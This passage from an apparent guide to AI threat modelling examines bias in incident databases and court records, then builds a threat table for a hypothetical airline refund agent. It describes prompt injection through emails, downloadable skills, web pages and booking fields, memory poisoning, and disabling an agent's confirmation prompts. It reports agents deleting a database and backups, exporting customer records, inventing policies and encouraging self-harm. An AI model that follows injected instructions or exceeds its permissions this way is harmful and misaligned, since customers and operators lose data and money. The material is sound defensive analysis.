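| Chance of passing each stage | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of passing all six | 0.9⁶ = 53% | 0.5⁶ = 1.6% |
| Expected records | 531 | 156 |

Ranking the two harms by their recorded incidents would put the conspicuous one far ahead. Losses multiply across the stages of reporting, so even a 0.5 chance of passing each stage can leave only a small share of incidents in the record.

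A low chance at a single stage can have the same effect. If the conspicuous harm kept its 0.9 chance at five stages but had only a 0.01 chance of disclosure, perhaps because victims signed confidentiality agreements, its 1,000 events would produce about six records.

### How the AI Incident Database gets its cases

The last stages of the filter depend heavily on who submits reports and what they read. *From Incidents to Insights* estimates that a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media reach the AIID, and that the articles are almost all in English. News outlets also prefer surprising or controversial events. When Agarwal and Nene examined the database in May 2024, the most common sources were the *Guardian* (143 reports), the *Verge* (95) and the *New York Times* (94).

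Agarwal and Nene found that 424 of the 905 incidents in AIAAIC, which recorded countries, came from the United States and only 21 from India. Some of that gap may reflect how much AI each country uses, but a database compiled by English-reading volunteers would show a gap even if failures were evenly spread.

By the spring of 2026, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AIID. Most contributors send in articles they come across rather than searching systematically, though some use keyword alerts or translation software. In Agarwal and Nene's data, one person had submitted 149 incidents, or 23% of the total. If that person had stopped, the database might have grown noticeably more slowly without AI becoming any safer.

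The interests of the main contributors can also create clusters of reported incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. A small team of editors had submitted many of the reports on police systems, so the cluster might reflect what those editors were following more than how often ShotSpotter fails compared with other police technology.

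The number of reports attached to an incident is a poor measure of public attention. It ranged from 1 to 58 in the data behind *From Incidents to Insights*, but one person often submits many of the articles about a single incident. One prolific contributor described stopping when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when time ran out. A high count may therefore only reflect how much time a contributor had.

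Companies could fill some of these gaps by adding their own accounts. Since 2023, the editors have labelled official responses from developers and deployers. *From Incidents to Insights* examined 163 reports with that label and found that only five were proactive official responses. None of the five had enough technical detail for another company to learn much about the cause.

A larger database may not contain many more separate cases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found 85 matches for 2024 and 2025. Removing duplicates and articles about general trends left four individual cases.

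### Selection in court cases

Court records are also selective, because most people with a grievance never sue and many who do sue settle. Older American research found that fewer than one in ten victims of medical malpractice or defective products took legal action. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, put the settlement rate in the United States at about two-thirds. If both figures applied to AI harms, at most about three in a hundred victims would get a court decision.

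The remaining cases are not a random selection either. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) argues that close cases are the most likely to go to trial. In the paper's model, both sides know the legal standard but can misjudge the facts, and they go to trial only if they disagree enough about the likely result to justify the extra cost.

Suppose a dispute is worth $10,000, and a trial would cost the two sides $2,000 more in total than a settlement. In a close case, a moderate disagreement about the facts might lead the plaintiff to expect a 50% chance of winning while the defendant puts it at 16%. The plaintiff then expects to gain $5,000 and the defendant expects to lose $1,600. This $3,400 gap exceeds the $2,000 they would save by settling, so they go to trial. In a very weak case, the same disagreement about the facts might lead to estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%.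 The two sides are then only $210 apart, so they settle. A very strong case settles for the same reason.

Klerman and Lee conclude that the general point, that tried cases differ from settled ones, has held up well. Priest and Klein's more famous prediction, that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of all trials, has had only modest support.

The best evidence comes from a study in which Studdert and Mello asked experts to review the files of malpractice claims, including those that had settled. Only 10% of claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of claims without one. If there were 100 claims of each kind, 33 would go to trial, and only 10 of those would involve an error. Someone who read only trial records would conclude that about 30% of claims involved errors, when half did.

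The bias varies in direction, and sometimes it is hard to find. Klerman and Lee describe a study of tax disputes in which larger cases were more likely to go to trial. In New York, lawyers who work for a share of the winnings must file a statement with the courts after each case, including any settlement amount. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) used these statements and found that 84% of cases settled and that the average recovery was almost exactly the same in settled and litigated cases. Threat modelers therefore have no standard correction to apply to AI lawsuits.

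Courts and publishers narrow the sample further when they choose which rulings to publish. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990) compared published and unpublished employment discrimination cases. It describes disputes as a pyramid with a few appeals at the top, and suggests that the base is especially wide for employment discrimination. Complaints about AI hiring tools fall into the same area of law, so the few published rulings on them may represent only a very small share of the disputes.

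Settlements can reduce both the number of incidents that become public and the detail available about them. If the two sides settle before anyone files a lawsuit, the incident may leave no public trace. If they settle afterwards, as Character.AI and Google agreed to do in January 2026 in lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health harms, the public may see little more than the complaint.

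Priest and Klein's model also suggests that a failure can disappear from court rulings while it continues to happen. When Moffatt brought the claim against Air Canada, it was unclear whether an airline had to honour what its chatbot said. Once the answer is clear, an airline facing a similar complaint has good reason to settle quickly. The number of rulings could then fall because the law had become predictable, even if chatbots were still giving customers false refund policies.

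Insurers see many claims that the public does not. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared database of AI incidents that combines public reports with insurers' private data. It cites the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice claims and turned them into safety recommendations that helped reduce deaths. Pooled claims would still omit people who never complained, but confidentiality between the two sides of a claim would hide fewer incidents.

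### How much goes unreported in medicine

Nobody has measured what share of AI failures reaches a public database. Drug side effects are a rough analogy. Doctors have reported suspected side effects to central authorities for decades, and researchers can compare those reports with the number of side effects they find by monitoring patients more closely.

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. The figure was still 85% in studies that looked for a specific serious side effect of a specific drug, so serious side effects are reported more often, but most still go unreported.

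Applying the 94% under-reporting rate from the drug studies to AI incidents would be a mistake. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82%, where each report stands for between five and six actual cases, to 98%, where each stands for fifty. With that much variation among drugs, there is little reason to expect one multiplier to work for chatbots, hiring software and self-driving cars.

AI incidents may go unreported more often than adverse drug reactions. Drug reports come from trained professionals who know what the patient took, whereas a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. But AI systems can keep complete logs, and a screenshot is much easier to share than a medical file. The drug studies mainly show that even an established reporting system, run by people who understand its purpose, can miss most adverse reactions.

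Medical devices that contain AI are closer in subject. Manufacturers in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports linked to 823 devices from 2010 to 2023, or little more than one per device. Nobody knows how many failures there were, so these figures don't measure under-reporting. The devices may be very safe, or hospitals may not notice their failures.

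Obvious failures also seem more likely to be reported. *More than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied 266 reports from 2015 to 2021 and attributed 93% of the events to the device and 7% to how people used it, but the use-related events were about four times as likely to cause harm. A blurred image is easy to recognise as a malfunction, but a doctor who trusts a wrong result from a machine that appears to be working may never find out it was wrong. The same could be true of an employee who relies on an AI office assistant.

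Both comparisons involve regulated products and professional users, so they are most relevant to AI in hospitals and similar settings. They are much less relevant to a customer-service agent, for which no authority expects incident reports.

### What biased records can still show

A biased sample is still good evidence that something can happen. One well-documented case in which hidden text makes an agent transfer money is enough to put that threat on the airline's list, regardless of how the case became public, if the report is true and the airline's system resembles the one that failed. The absence of reported cases is much weaker evidence that a threat isn't real, because incidents may happen without becoming public.

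*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that recorded harm sets a minimum for actual harm. This holds only once someone has removed duplicates and unfounded claims, as the fall from 85 matches to four cases shows. The minimum may also be too far below the actual amount to help much in setting priorities.

The paper's case study was about conversations in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AIID had 12 matching entries for 2025, while a fuller estimate came to about 4 million conversations that year. That estimate combined the number of American chatbot users with OpenAI's data on how often its models responded badly and its statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

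The two numbers measure different things, so their ratio is not a rate of under-reporting. Most of the 4 million conversations probably did not lead to a physical injury, while some of the 12 entries described many conversations at once. The 4 million estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. The paper treats the estimate as uncertain by about a factor of two, but even 2 million would be far more than anyone could guess from 12 entries.

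Biased records are most promising for tracking trends, at least in principle. If a database captures 2% of a certain kind of failure every year, the records will double when the failures do. An analyst would still have to correct for growth in use before concluding that the systems had become more dangerous.

But the share has to stay the same. In the invented example above, raising the quiet harm's chance at each stage from 0.5 to 0.6 would roughly triple its records, from 156 to 467, with no additional failures. A famous lawsuit, a new reporting law or one more active contributor could easily cause a change of that size.

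Something like this may have happened with chatbots and self-harm. Matching entries in the AIID rose sixfold, from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The AIID count showed the right direction but greatly overstated the rate of increase. Because the counts are so small, and only six of the 12 entries are about individual people, even the agreement in direction could be luck.

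## Building a threat model from incident records

A team that builds a threat model from incidents has to work out which failures at other organisations could also happen to its own system. The work has six steps:

1. Choose which records to search and which cases to keep.
2. Merge records that describe the same event.
3. Code each case for its cause, its path and its harm.
4. Restate the failure in general terms, without the particular product.
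5. Check whether the modelled system has the conditions that made the failure possible.
6. Rank the threats that remain.

Researchers have done the first three steps for hundreds of cases. The last three depend on the particular system, so the airline has to do them itself.

### Choosing cases and merging duplicates

A keyword search misses many relevant cases because an article about an AI agent may never use the word "agent". In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched the AIID and AIAAIC for the names of 98 agent products, the databases' "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. This produced 979 candidates from 3,754 records. After merging 29 duplicates, they read the linked reports and rejected 255 cases that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no failure between the agent and the people around it, which left 695 incidents.

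They then read a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the total. But none of the 23 needed a new category of failure, which is reassuring for a threat model because another example of a known failure rarely adds a threat.

Searching both the AIID and AIAAIC helps, because only six of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title appeared in both. This overlap also suggests that some duplicates remain among the 695. The six shared incidents were more than a third of the AIID's 16 with "agent" in the title, but Wang and colleagues found a match for fewer than a tenth of all their AIID candidates.

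*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) merged duplicates more thoroughly. The team collected 602 candidates from 17 types of source and compared their identifiers, quotations, vendors, dates and titles. A person reviewed every proposed match, and 487 records remained after merging. A campaign with many malicious files counts as one record. A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it count as two if the attack has its own source and may have caused harm of its own.

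The registry also separates "realized" harm from "demonstrated" capability. EchoLeak is classed as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. Realized harm appears in 38% of the records, but this share mostly reflects who publishes. Only 5 of the 285 records from researchers' demonstrations and responsible disclosures involve realized harm, compared with 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker. If security researchers published more demonstrations, the share could fall even if agents were no safer. The registry's compilers also work for a company that sells security products for agents.

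*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that the AIID has a category, "variants", for separate events that resemble an earlier incident in their causes, harms and system characteristics. In a threat model, a variant belongs on the same row as the original incident, as further evidence that the failure recurs.

### Coding cause, path and harm

Since incident reports seldom give the technical cause, Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed a way to code causes from incomplete reports. It covers a system's goals, methods and failures, so it is known as GMF:

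1. The coder records what the system was for, such as translation. This is nearly always clear.
2. The coder looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and infers which technology the system probably used.
3. The coder infers likely causes from the technology, the similar incidents and expert knowledge.
4. The coder links each label to a passage in the report and marks it "known" or "potential".

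Coders marked 49% of the GMF labels on the first 41 incidents as known, including the labels for goals. If every goal was known, only about 39% of the labels for technology and cause were. Coders also partly infer causes from the labels on earlier incidents, which could make a wrong guess look like a pattern. Krawczyk and colleagues found in 2026 that most AIID entries had no GMF labels.

Records about agents also lack details a team needs to decide whether its own system could fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues note that neither AIAAIC nor the AIID records how independently an agent was working, whether it had to pass a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. For 390 of the 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry, the sources do not explain how the safeguards performed. The field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487.

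One solution is to accept only incidents with a documented cause. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) used this rule to collect 150 failures of systems with at least two interacting AI components, 97 from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. Only 31 began in the step where a model generates its output. The others began in document retrieval (38), tools (29), the coordination of steps (28) or the connections between components (24). A journalist might describe many of these others simply as AI mistakes. But this sample has its own bias. It consists of faults that engineers noticed and investigated, such as endless retries, and may contain few harms to people outside the company.

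When the cause is unknown, the team can still use the case if it keeps facts and guesses apart. In 2025 the AI support agent of Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, invented a company policy. The airline might code the case like this:

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| System | A support agent that answered customers under the name "Sam" | Known |
| Path | Customers asked about a login bug; the agent blamed a one-device policy that did not exist; customers took this as official | Known |
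| Harm | Public complaints and reports of cancelled subscriptions | Known |
| Cause | The model made up the rule, or misread a real document | Potential |
| Missing safeguard | Nobody compared the answer with the company's actual policies | Potential |

### Categories that came from incidents

Researchers who code hundreds of incidents often find that their initial categories don't fit. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) began with a list of tactics from earlier research, much of which relied on hypothetical scenarios. They revised the list as they read media reports from January 2023 to March 2024, and their final sample had 191 cases.

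Nearly nine in ten cases used the ordinary abilities of generative AI, such as imitating a voice, and required little technical skill. The most common goals were to influence public opinion (27%), to make money from products and services (21%) and to commit fraud (18%). All 11 examples of prompt injection came from researchers, and the study found only two real-world compromises of AI systems themselves. One was a tool that artists use to spoil training data taken from their work, and the other was a chatbot without the usual restrictions.

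Earlier lists had underplayed this kind of simple misuse, as well as uses that broke no rules, such as political campaigns publishing flattering material without disclosing that AI had generated it. But Marchal and colleagues excluded accidents by definition, and their sample has the usual biases of media reports.

The results are also out of date. A team that ranked its threats by these counts in 2024 would have put prompt injection near the bottom. By September 2026, Kumar and colleagues had 110 records of real-world attacks or attempted attacks involving AI agents and similar systems, and 92 of these incidents caused harm. Not all of them were prompt injections, but attacks on deployed systems were clearly no longer confined to research.

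Li and colleagues classified 499 incidents, including accidents, from the AIID and AIAAIC. Two researchers coded each incident for the type of output, who was harmed, what the harm was and which failures contributed. They started with a list of failures from earlier work on engineering faults, then added a group for failures in how people used a system because so many incidents involved them. That group became the largest.

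| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, or false claims presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection and use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Uses that the developer did not anticipate (6) |

An incident can involve several failures. When a lawyer submits court cases that a model invented, for example, the model hallucinated and the lawyer didn't check its output.

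Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that were not using the AI system. The study also added a harm, "overburdening ecosystems", that was missing from the lists it started with. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-written submissions that they closed their submission portals. The airline might not have thought of this threat, but its agent is exposed to it because anyone can send the agent email.

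Velázquez and colleagues had found the opposite in 639 incidents with all kinds of AI, where most of the harm fell on the direct user. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to generative AI. Part of it may come from the earlier study's use of language models to classify its incidents. Li and colleagues also assumed the worst when a report was unclear. For instance, after a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the case as if the decision had been wrong. Their counts therefore include some harms that may not have happened.

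### From another company's failure to the airline's agent

The airline's team now has to describe each failure at a useful level of detail. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers persuaded it to set prices to zero, give away stock and buy a live fish, and the business went broke. The description "an agent loses money on a vending machine" is too specific to apply to an airline, and "an AI system makes bad decisions" is so vague that it applies to everything. A more useful description is "people who want a concession keep talking to the agent until it grants one".

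That version requires that the agent can give away something of value, that the people who benefit can talk to it directly, and that nobody approves each concession. The airline's agent meets all three conditions for refunds of up to $300.

Other cases fail the test. Gatemand (2026), in *Airline's AI rebooks passengers without asking*, reports that an American Airlines system moved passengers off flights they could still have caught, with no human check. The agent in the example can look up bookings but not change them, which seems to rule out both this incident and one in which an agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while exploring the booking software. However, a passenger could also lose their seat through an unrequested refund if the refund tool cancels the ticket when it returns the money. Whether it does is unclear from the airline's description of the tool, so the team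 would have to find out.

The team building the threat model should also test the agent's permissions rather than rely on the documentation. At PocketOS, a coding agent used an access token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed it to delete data, and the agent erased the company's main database and backups in about nine seconds.

Some incidents apply only partly to the system being modeled. An agent at a financial firm reportedly exported 45,000 customer records after a request that sounded like routine administration. The airline's agent needs a booking number for each lookup, so a leak on that scale would take many requests. The evidence is also thin, since Wang and colleagues cite only one AIAAIC entry for the case.

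### Why the most recorded threat may not deserve the top rank

The simplest way to rank threats would be to count the incidents behind each one. But a count combines three quantities:

recorded count = exposure × harm per exposure × probability of being recorded

Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. In this invented example, a chatbot becomes safer while its recorded incidents triple:

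| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Harms per 10,000 conversations | 1 | 0.5 |
| Actual harms | 100 | 150 |
| Probability of being recorded | 2% | 4% |
| Recorded incidents | 2 | 6 |

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tries to separate these quantities. The analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm for two periods, preferably from direct measurements, otherwise from indirect data or expert judgment. If even experts can't agree on a rough range, the analyst gives no estimate.

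The result is one of four main categories. A risk is "escalating" if harm per exposure rises while exposure grows or stays level, and "mitigating" if exposure grows but harm per exposure does not. It is "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but harm per exposure does not fall, and "receding" if harm per exposure falls and exposure does not grow. If the trends are too uncertain or too flat, the risk is "unclassifiable".

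In the case study on chatbots and self-harm, the opportunity was a conversation in which an American user sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event was a response that encouraged or did not discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations of this kind (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
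| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The best estimate was therefore "mitigating", meaning that a conversation of this kind became safer on average, although the number of harmful responses rose. If the harm estimates could be wrong by up to a factor of two and the exposure estimates by up to a factor of 1.5, the method gave a probability of 58.6% to "mitigating", 9.8% to "escalating" and 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

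Even this cautious result depends heavily on one company, OpenAI. The harm estimate multiplies exposure by the share of bad responses from ChatGPT's default model, which the study put at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Any error in the number of conversations therefore largely cancels out of the share. The estimated improvement is based on OpenAI's tests of its own models. The yearly average also does not show that the estimated rate only began to improve in August 2025.

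The airline is in a better position because it has the agent's logs. It could measure how many refund emails per month get an answer that contradicts the fare rules. If it checked a random sample of 400 replies to refund emails and found 6 wrong answers, it would estimate an error rate of about 1.5%, without relying on journalists to notice the errors.

Old incidents are particularly weak evidence of how often agents fail today. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and they expect insurers' models of past losses to lag behind. So it makes sense for the airline to use public records to show that a failure is possible, its own logs to estimate how often it happens, and its system's limits to judge how much damage the failure could do.

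### The airline's threat table

The table below follows from these steps. C1 to C7 are the components in the airline's description of its system.

| Rank | Threat | Cases behind it | Path | Possible harm | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | A stranger gets the agent to reveal passengers' booking details | EchoLeak; the export of 45,000 records | C1 → C3 → C5 → C1 | Loss of private data, which nobody can undo | Release a booking only to the email address on it; limit lookups |
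| I2 | Hidden or encoded text in an email triggers a refund | The Morse code transfer by a bot linked to Grok | C1 → C2 → C3 → C6 | Repeated losses of up to $300 | Have ordinary software check every refund against the fare rules |
| I3 | Employees notice a fault but can't stop the agent quickly | An agent that kept deleting a user's email; a telecom bot that kept dispatching technicians | C3 → C6 or C1 | Up to about $25,000 an hour in refunds | Add a switch that turns off C6 without going through the agent |
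| I4 | Customers talk the agent into refunds that the rules forbid | The vending business | C1 → C3 → C6 | Steady losses as customers share what works | Use the same check as for I2; limit repeat requests |
| I5 | The agent states a rule that doesn't exist | *Moffatt v. Air Canada*; Cursor's support agent | C4 or C3 → C1 | Compensation and lost customers | Quote the current rule in each reply; check a sample |
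| I6 | AI-written claims flood the mailbox | Magazines that closed their submission portals | C1 → C3 → C6 | Delays and refunds on false claims | Require a valid booking; limit claims per booking |

The figure for I3 is a worst case. At 2,000 emails a day, about 83 arrive each hour, and 83 refunds of $300 come to roughly $25,000.

The order is a matter of judgment. I5 has the strongest evidence, because a tribunal confirmed the facts in the Air Canada case, and it may well be the most frequent. It ranks low because each mistake is likely to cost hundreds of dollars and the airline can compensate the customer. I1 ranks first although EchoLeak had no known victims. The airline's agent would be easier to exploit than Copilot in one respect, because it replies directly to whoever wrote the email, so an attacker would not need to extract the data through an image link.

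The table has no row for a customer who uses an AI agent to negotiate with the airline's agent, and none of Wang and colleagues' 695 incidents involved agents acting for parties with conflicting interests. But a customer's agent could try hundreds of versions of a refund request, far more persistently than the vending machine's customers did, and learn which ones succeed. At least one real airline already restricts customers' agents. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that United considers such bookings a security risk and a possible violation of federal rules.

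Wrong refusals, which passengers may never notice, are also missing because none of the chosen cases involved one. The airline can look for them in the sample of replies it needs for I5 if it checks refusals as well as promises.

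## Building a threat model from a catalogue

A team working from a catalogue would probably have found the threat of wrong refusals, which is missing from the airline's incident-based table. OWASP's list for language-model applications has an entry for misinformation, which fits both wrong refusals and false promises. But catalogues also have gaps, which depend on how their compilers choose what to include.

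| Catalogue | What gets a threat in | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Evidence that an attack technique works, at least in research | Monthly since 2026 |
| OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications | Practitioners' votes, up to the 2025 list | Lists for 2023 and 2025, then a change of method in 2026 |
| OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications | The judgment of contributing experts | First list in December 2025 |
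| NIST AI 100-2 | Published research on attacks | Editions for 2023 and 2025 |
| Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures | Red teaming and expert judgment | April 2025, then a revision after a year of red teaming |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | A mention in someone else's list of risks | Occasional additions |

### How ATLAS grows

An ATLAS entry defines a technique, places it under a tactic, and links it to countermeasures and case studies. The catalogue has grown quickly since September 2025, when MITRE counted 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports 84 techniques by November, and AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), which summarises MITRE's data file for May 2026, reports 101. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* puts the May total at about 170 with sub-techniques. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* gives 178 techniques, probably including sub-techniques,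 and 68 case studies.

A team should therefore write down which release of the catalogue it used. The airline's 462 technique-component pairs in September 2025 would have become 707 by May 2026, even if its agent had not changed.

Many of the new techniques involve agents. MITRE developed the September 2025 additions with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project in which 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and five banks but no airlines, helped to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Threats that these organisations encounter or study are presumably more likely to be included.

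Comparisons between catalogues go out of date just as fast. The December 2025 *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* gives ATLAS a "no" for "multi-agent/tools" coverage, although MITRE had added several techniques involving agents' tools three months earlier. Cisco gives its own framework a "yes" on all seven dimensions compared.

A discovery can now become an ATLAS entry within weeks. MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an agent that can carry out tasks on a user's computer without continuous supervision. Its report, dated February 9, 2026, covers four cases from the previous 15 days:

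- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read stored passwords and, by chatting with the agent, gain full control of the software container in which it ran.
- Researchers hid a malicious prompt in a "skill", an add-on that users can download. They also exploited flaws in the download site to make the skill look trustworthy, and MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
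- A researcher built a web link that could take over the user's computer after one click, by changing the agent's settings and switching off its requests for confirmation.
- The security company HiddenLayer put instructions on a web page that made the agent run a script. The script planted further instructions in the agent's future prompts, so an attacker could keep sending it commands.

MITRE identified seven new techniques in this work. Security researchers were behind all four cases, so the AI Incident Database would probably classify most of them as issues.

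### What the maturity labels mean for ranking

Purely imagined attacks don't qualify for even the lowest maturity label in ATLAS, "feasible". Attacks described in published research can be missing too. In *Securing AI Systems* (2025), Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu of Japan's AI Safety Institute describe several attacks from the literature that they could not find in ATLAS.

MITRE's notes on the release that introduced the maturity labels do not say how many techniques are at each level, but the labels are in the catalogue's data file, and users can now filter the ATLAS website by maturity. Cunningham and Dotter present the filter as a way to prioritise threats, and MITRE's OpenClaw report treats maturity as a proxy for how likely an attack is in the real world.

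The "realized" label is a rough proxy. One attack by one threat actor is enough to earn it, so it covers both techniques that someone used once and techniques that criminals use every day. The label also depends on attacks being noticed and reported. If thieves used a technique for years and nobody noticed, it would stay at "demonstrated".

The label can also vary with the context. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Injection*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, has the label "realized", but MITRE's OpenClaw report rates prompt injection as "demonstrated". MITRE may have considered only attacks on OpenClaw, for which it had no confirmed criminal case.

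The airline would be wrong to filter out everything below "realized". In cost harvesting, an attacker sends useless or expensive requests to run up the victim's bill. PromptRiskDB's *AI Security Reference* lists two cost-harvesting sub-techniques as "feasible". But anyone can email the airline's agent, and the airline pays to process every email, so this attack would take almost no skill.

### OWASP's votes

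OWASP assembled nearly 500 experts to produce its first list of threats to language-model applications in 2023, and more than 125 of them contributed actively. They wrote up 43 possible threats in about a month and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. The 2025 list also has ten entries, and it added the leakage of system prompts (an application's standing instructions) and weaknesses in the databases that many applications use to search documents.

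Voting can identify a threat before it has harmed anyone, which incident counts can't do. Votes can also reflect whatever practitioners happened to be discussing that year, and OWASP did not bring incident data into the process until 2026. Because the list has a fixed length, at least 33 of the 43 original proposals did not get their own entry, although the voters may have folded some into others. A threat's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it isn't real.

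OWASP's list for agentic applications covers systems that plan and use tools, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. Kiribuchi and colleagues find OWASP's list for language models clear and practical, but point out that it gives little insight into what capabilities an attacker needs. An ATLAS technique with its case studies is more useful for that.

### Lists from NIST, Microsoft and MIT

NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and its 2025 edition draws on more than 400 publications. NIST sorts attacks by type of system and then by the attacker's objective, so the same attack can appear more than once. Kiribuchi and colleagues note that NIST gives "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" separate numbers, though the two entries describe identical attacks. They sort attacks by method instead and get only eleven types. Their single type for prompt injection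 corresponds to six NIST entries and four ATLAS techniques.

The number of entries about a threat is thus a poor guide to its importance. But the repetition in NIST's list can help a threat modeler. Its separate entries for extracting the prompt, leaking information from users' conversations and compromising connected resources show that one method can have several consequences.

Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures separates security failures from safety failures, which need no attacker. It also separates new failures from those that already affected other AI systems. The April 2025 version includes an experiment on an email assistant with a long-term memory. An attacker's email got the assistant to memorise an instruction to forward certain messages. The attack worked in about 40% of attempts, and in more than 80% after the researchers told the assistant to check its memory before replying,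 a change meant to make it more helpful.

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026). The repository's compilers sort the risks separately by cause and by subject, such as privacy or misinformation.

The source frameworks overlap only partly. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) compared the first 43 frameworks across 23 subject areas. The average framework mentioned 34% of the areas, or about eight, and the broadest covered 70%. Two frameworks that each picked eight areas at random would share about three. Real frameworks probably share more, because some areas are popular, but a team that uses a single framework will still miss whole areas.

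Many of the risks in the repository, such as the concentration of power, concern society as a whole, and the airline could do little about them. It makes more sense for the team to go through the 23 areas once to check for missing subjects than to apply 1,725 risks to each component.

### From STRIDE to a procedure

Software engineers used short lists of threats long before they had catalogues of attacks on AI. The best-known list is STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. Each letter stands for one kind of threat.

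| Kind of threat | Example for the airline's agent |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone writes to the agent from a faked copy of a passenger's address |
| Tampering | Someone changes a fare rule in the document search (C4) |
| Repudiation | A customer denies having requested a refund, and the log (C7) can't settle the matter |
| Information disclosure | The agent sends one passenger's itinerary to another |
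| Denial of service | Thousands of long emails keep the agent busy |
| Elevation of privilege | A stranger gains control of the refund tool (C6) through the agent |

In a common version of the method, the team chooses which of the six threat types to consider based on the kind of element in the diagram. For a running program, such as the prompt builder (C2), it considers all six. For a data flow, it considers only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and for an outside party, such as a customer, only spoofing and repudiation.

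The AI catalogues are more specific than STRIDE. STRIDE has no category that naturally fits a false answer nobody provoked, like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave, and it doesn't explain how an email could give a stranger control of the refund tool.

*Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*, a guide from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, combines the two kinds of list. A team following it draws a data flow diagram and identifies the critical components and flows, meaning those whose failure would defeat the system's purpose. The team then brainstorms threats with STRIDE or a similar method before looking for ATT&CK techniques that an attacker could use against the critical components. If the airline considered only the model, the booking system and the refund tool critical, it would have to check 303 pairs instead of 707 with the May 2026 release of ATLAS. However, it might miss attacks that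 reach a critical component through one that looks harmless.

For an AI system, the whole procedure could go as follows:

1. Draw the system, with its components, data flows and trust boundaries.
2. Choose the catalogues and record their versions.
3. Turn each entry into a concrete question about each component and data flow.
4. Discard the entries that can't apply, and write down why.
5. Merge entries that describe the same threat.
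6. Rank the threats that remain.

### Applying the entries to the airline's agent

Prompt injection illustrates the third step. The mailbox (C1) is the obvious way in, since a customer can write instructions in an email or hide them in an attachment. The prompt builder (C2) then joins this text with the airline's own instructions, and the model (C3) may follow either.

The next two components are easier to overlook. The document search (C4) includes notes on past complaints. The airline assumes that only employees can add documents, but an employee who pastes a customer's complaint into the notes also pastes any instructions hidden in it. The booking system (C5) belongs to the airline, but customers enter their own names and contact details. If someone types an instruction in a name field, the next booking lookup will pass it to the model.

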